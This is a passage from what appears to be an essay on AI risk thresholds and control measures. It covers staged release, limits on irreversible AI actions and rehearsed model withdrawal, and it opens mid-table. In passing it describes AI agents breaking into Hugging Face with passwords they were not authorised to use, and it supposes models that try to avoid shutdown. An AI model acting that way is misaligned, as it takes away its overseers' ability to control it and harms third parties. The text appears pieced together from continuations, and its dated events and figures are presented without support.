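| Astra models' hacking ability | Yes, but at an unknown time in training | Only at the next test | Probably hours, once someone decides | OpenAI judged so from its own tests | OpenAI |
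| Proposed limit on loss | Yes, once developers agree on one | Yes, inside each company | Unknown | No | Each company |
| Dependence on AI | None found | Slowly | Months to years | No | Users and employers |
| Loss of human control | Disputed | Perhaps only afterwards | Unknown | No | Companies and governments together |

Hosted models have no moment of commitment because they are the easiest to stop. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the moment of commitment is exactly when they are published.

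The cases also differ in what the threshold applies to. For a single act, such as publishing weights or starting a risky test, a developer doesn't need to forecast progress, but it has to finish its checks first, however long they take.

The trigger formula fits best when one developer is training one system. That developer chooses how often to test, can practise stopping, and can hold the model at its current level while looking for evidence that continuing is safe. The developer still has no value for L but can reduce every other term.

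For a whole field, T includes the time that governments and rival companies need to agree. If reaching agreement took two years and everything else stayed as in the illustration, the margin would be 35.5 points. If L were 174, the score of the best model in November 2026, negotiations would have had to begin at about 138 points, which OpenAI's first reasoning models reached in late 2024. Few governments would have considered those models an emergency. A developer that stopped alone would gain little time, because in October the best open-weight model was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart.

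### Staged release

A developer that doesn't know where L lies can at least approach it in small steps. It can stage a release by ability, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, by number of users, or by type of user. For example, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in November 2026 but kept its less restricted counterpart for vetted groups (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). A developer can also let a system suggest actions before allowing it to carry them out.

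*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares these choices for a company adopting AI. A company that deploys fully pays a cost it can't recover. One that waits can still decide either way, but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business. A pilot has a limited cost and lets the company learn this before making the main decision. However, the paper counts only the company's own gains and losses. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were a limited commitment for OpenAI, but much of the damage fell on somebody else.

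The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that a series of decisions is a set of options only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real decision to make at the next stage. Moonshot's two-stage release of Kimi K3.1 Pro was weak on the second condition because the company had already promised to publish the weights.

Small trials also miss rare harms. If 10,000 people use a system and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. Among 100 million users, that would be 30,000 people. A developer should therefore make each stage only modestly larger than the last and wait long enough for slow harms to appear, which is hard in a competitive market.

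### Limits on irreversible acts

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes three limits on what an AI system may do, whatever its score. The system may not make irreversible decisions on its own, such as using force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing software that spreads by itself. It may not directly control critical resources, such as weapons or privileged passwords. It also may not expand its own powers faster than a fixed rate without outside approval.

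One reason for such limits is that small risks add up. If each act has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, and the acts are independent, the chance of at least one loss in N acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At one in a million per act, a million acts have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one loss. An AI system working for millions of customers could perform that many in a day. But copies of the same model may not fail independently, because they might all make the same mistake at once. Losses would then be rarer but much larger.

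Shu and Wei present a theorem that these limits keep people in control even without proof that the AI is always right. The theorem is nearly true by definition, because a system that needs human approval for every important act is under human control as long as the approval is real. The limits are hard to enforce. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used its passwords without permission. Shu and Wei also expect competition to weaken human review, since checking takes time and money.

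Irreversible acts are also hard to list in advance. Li (2026) points out in *Metis AI* that a single keystroke can carry out a $500 million trade, so even a digital act can be impossible to undo. In the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each handover of a decision to AI might be reversible at the time, and only the handovers together would be hard to reverse.

Li also argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they leave out the value of keeping options open. This is true of a system that evaluates each decision as if no others will follow. But Arrow and Fisher's rule maximises expected value over both periods, so it includes the value of being able to choose later.

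These limits are practical because nobody needs to know L or trust a capability score to use them. For example, a bank can require two employees to approve every transfer above a certain size, whichever model proposes it.

### Rehearsed withdrawal and room to recover

Practising a withdrawal shortens T and lets the developer measure it instead of guessing. If the developer in the illustration could stop in one week instead of two months, its margin would fall from 9.8 points to 7.8. The developer could practise by switching all its customers to an older model for an hour every few months, recording what broke, and making the next exercise longer. The Fable 5 shutdown was an unplanned exercise, and it showed that restoring a model can also change it. When Fable 5 came back with stricter filters, its score on one benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June, according to AInauten's *Fable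 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*.

An exercise with cooperative customers doesn't test the harder cases, such as withdrawing a model that tries to avoid shutdown or one that a government department refuses to give up.

Preparing for a late stop raises L. Airports prepared by clearing the ground beyond their runways. For AI, equivalent measures include secure backups, software that organisations can repair quickly, records that let investigators reconstruct an attack, and staff who can still work by hand. If such measures raised L by five points, they would provide about four more months at the current rate of progress.

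They also protect against models that a careful developer cannot control, such as open-weight models and those of less careful rivals. People can start on them without predicting when a threshold will arrive. But they take time and money, as clearing the ground beyond runways did.

Developers can do little to make some harms reversible. Backups can't make stolen data private again or restore human control over AI that people can no longer stop. For these harms, developers have to depend on stopping early and on limits that hold.
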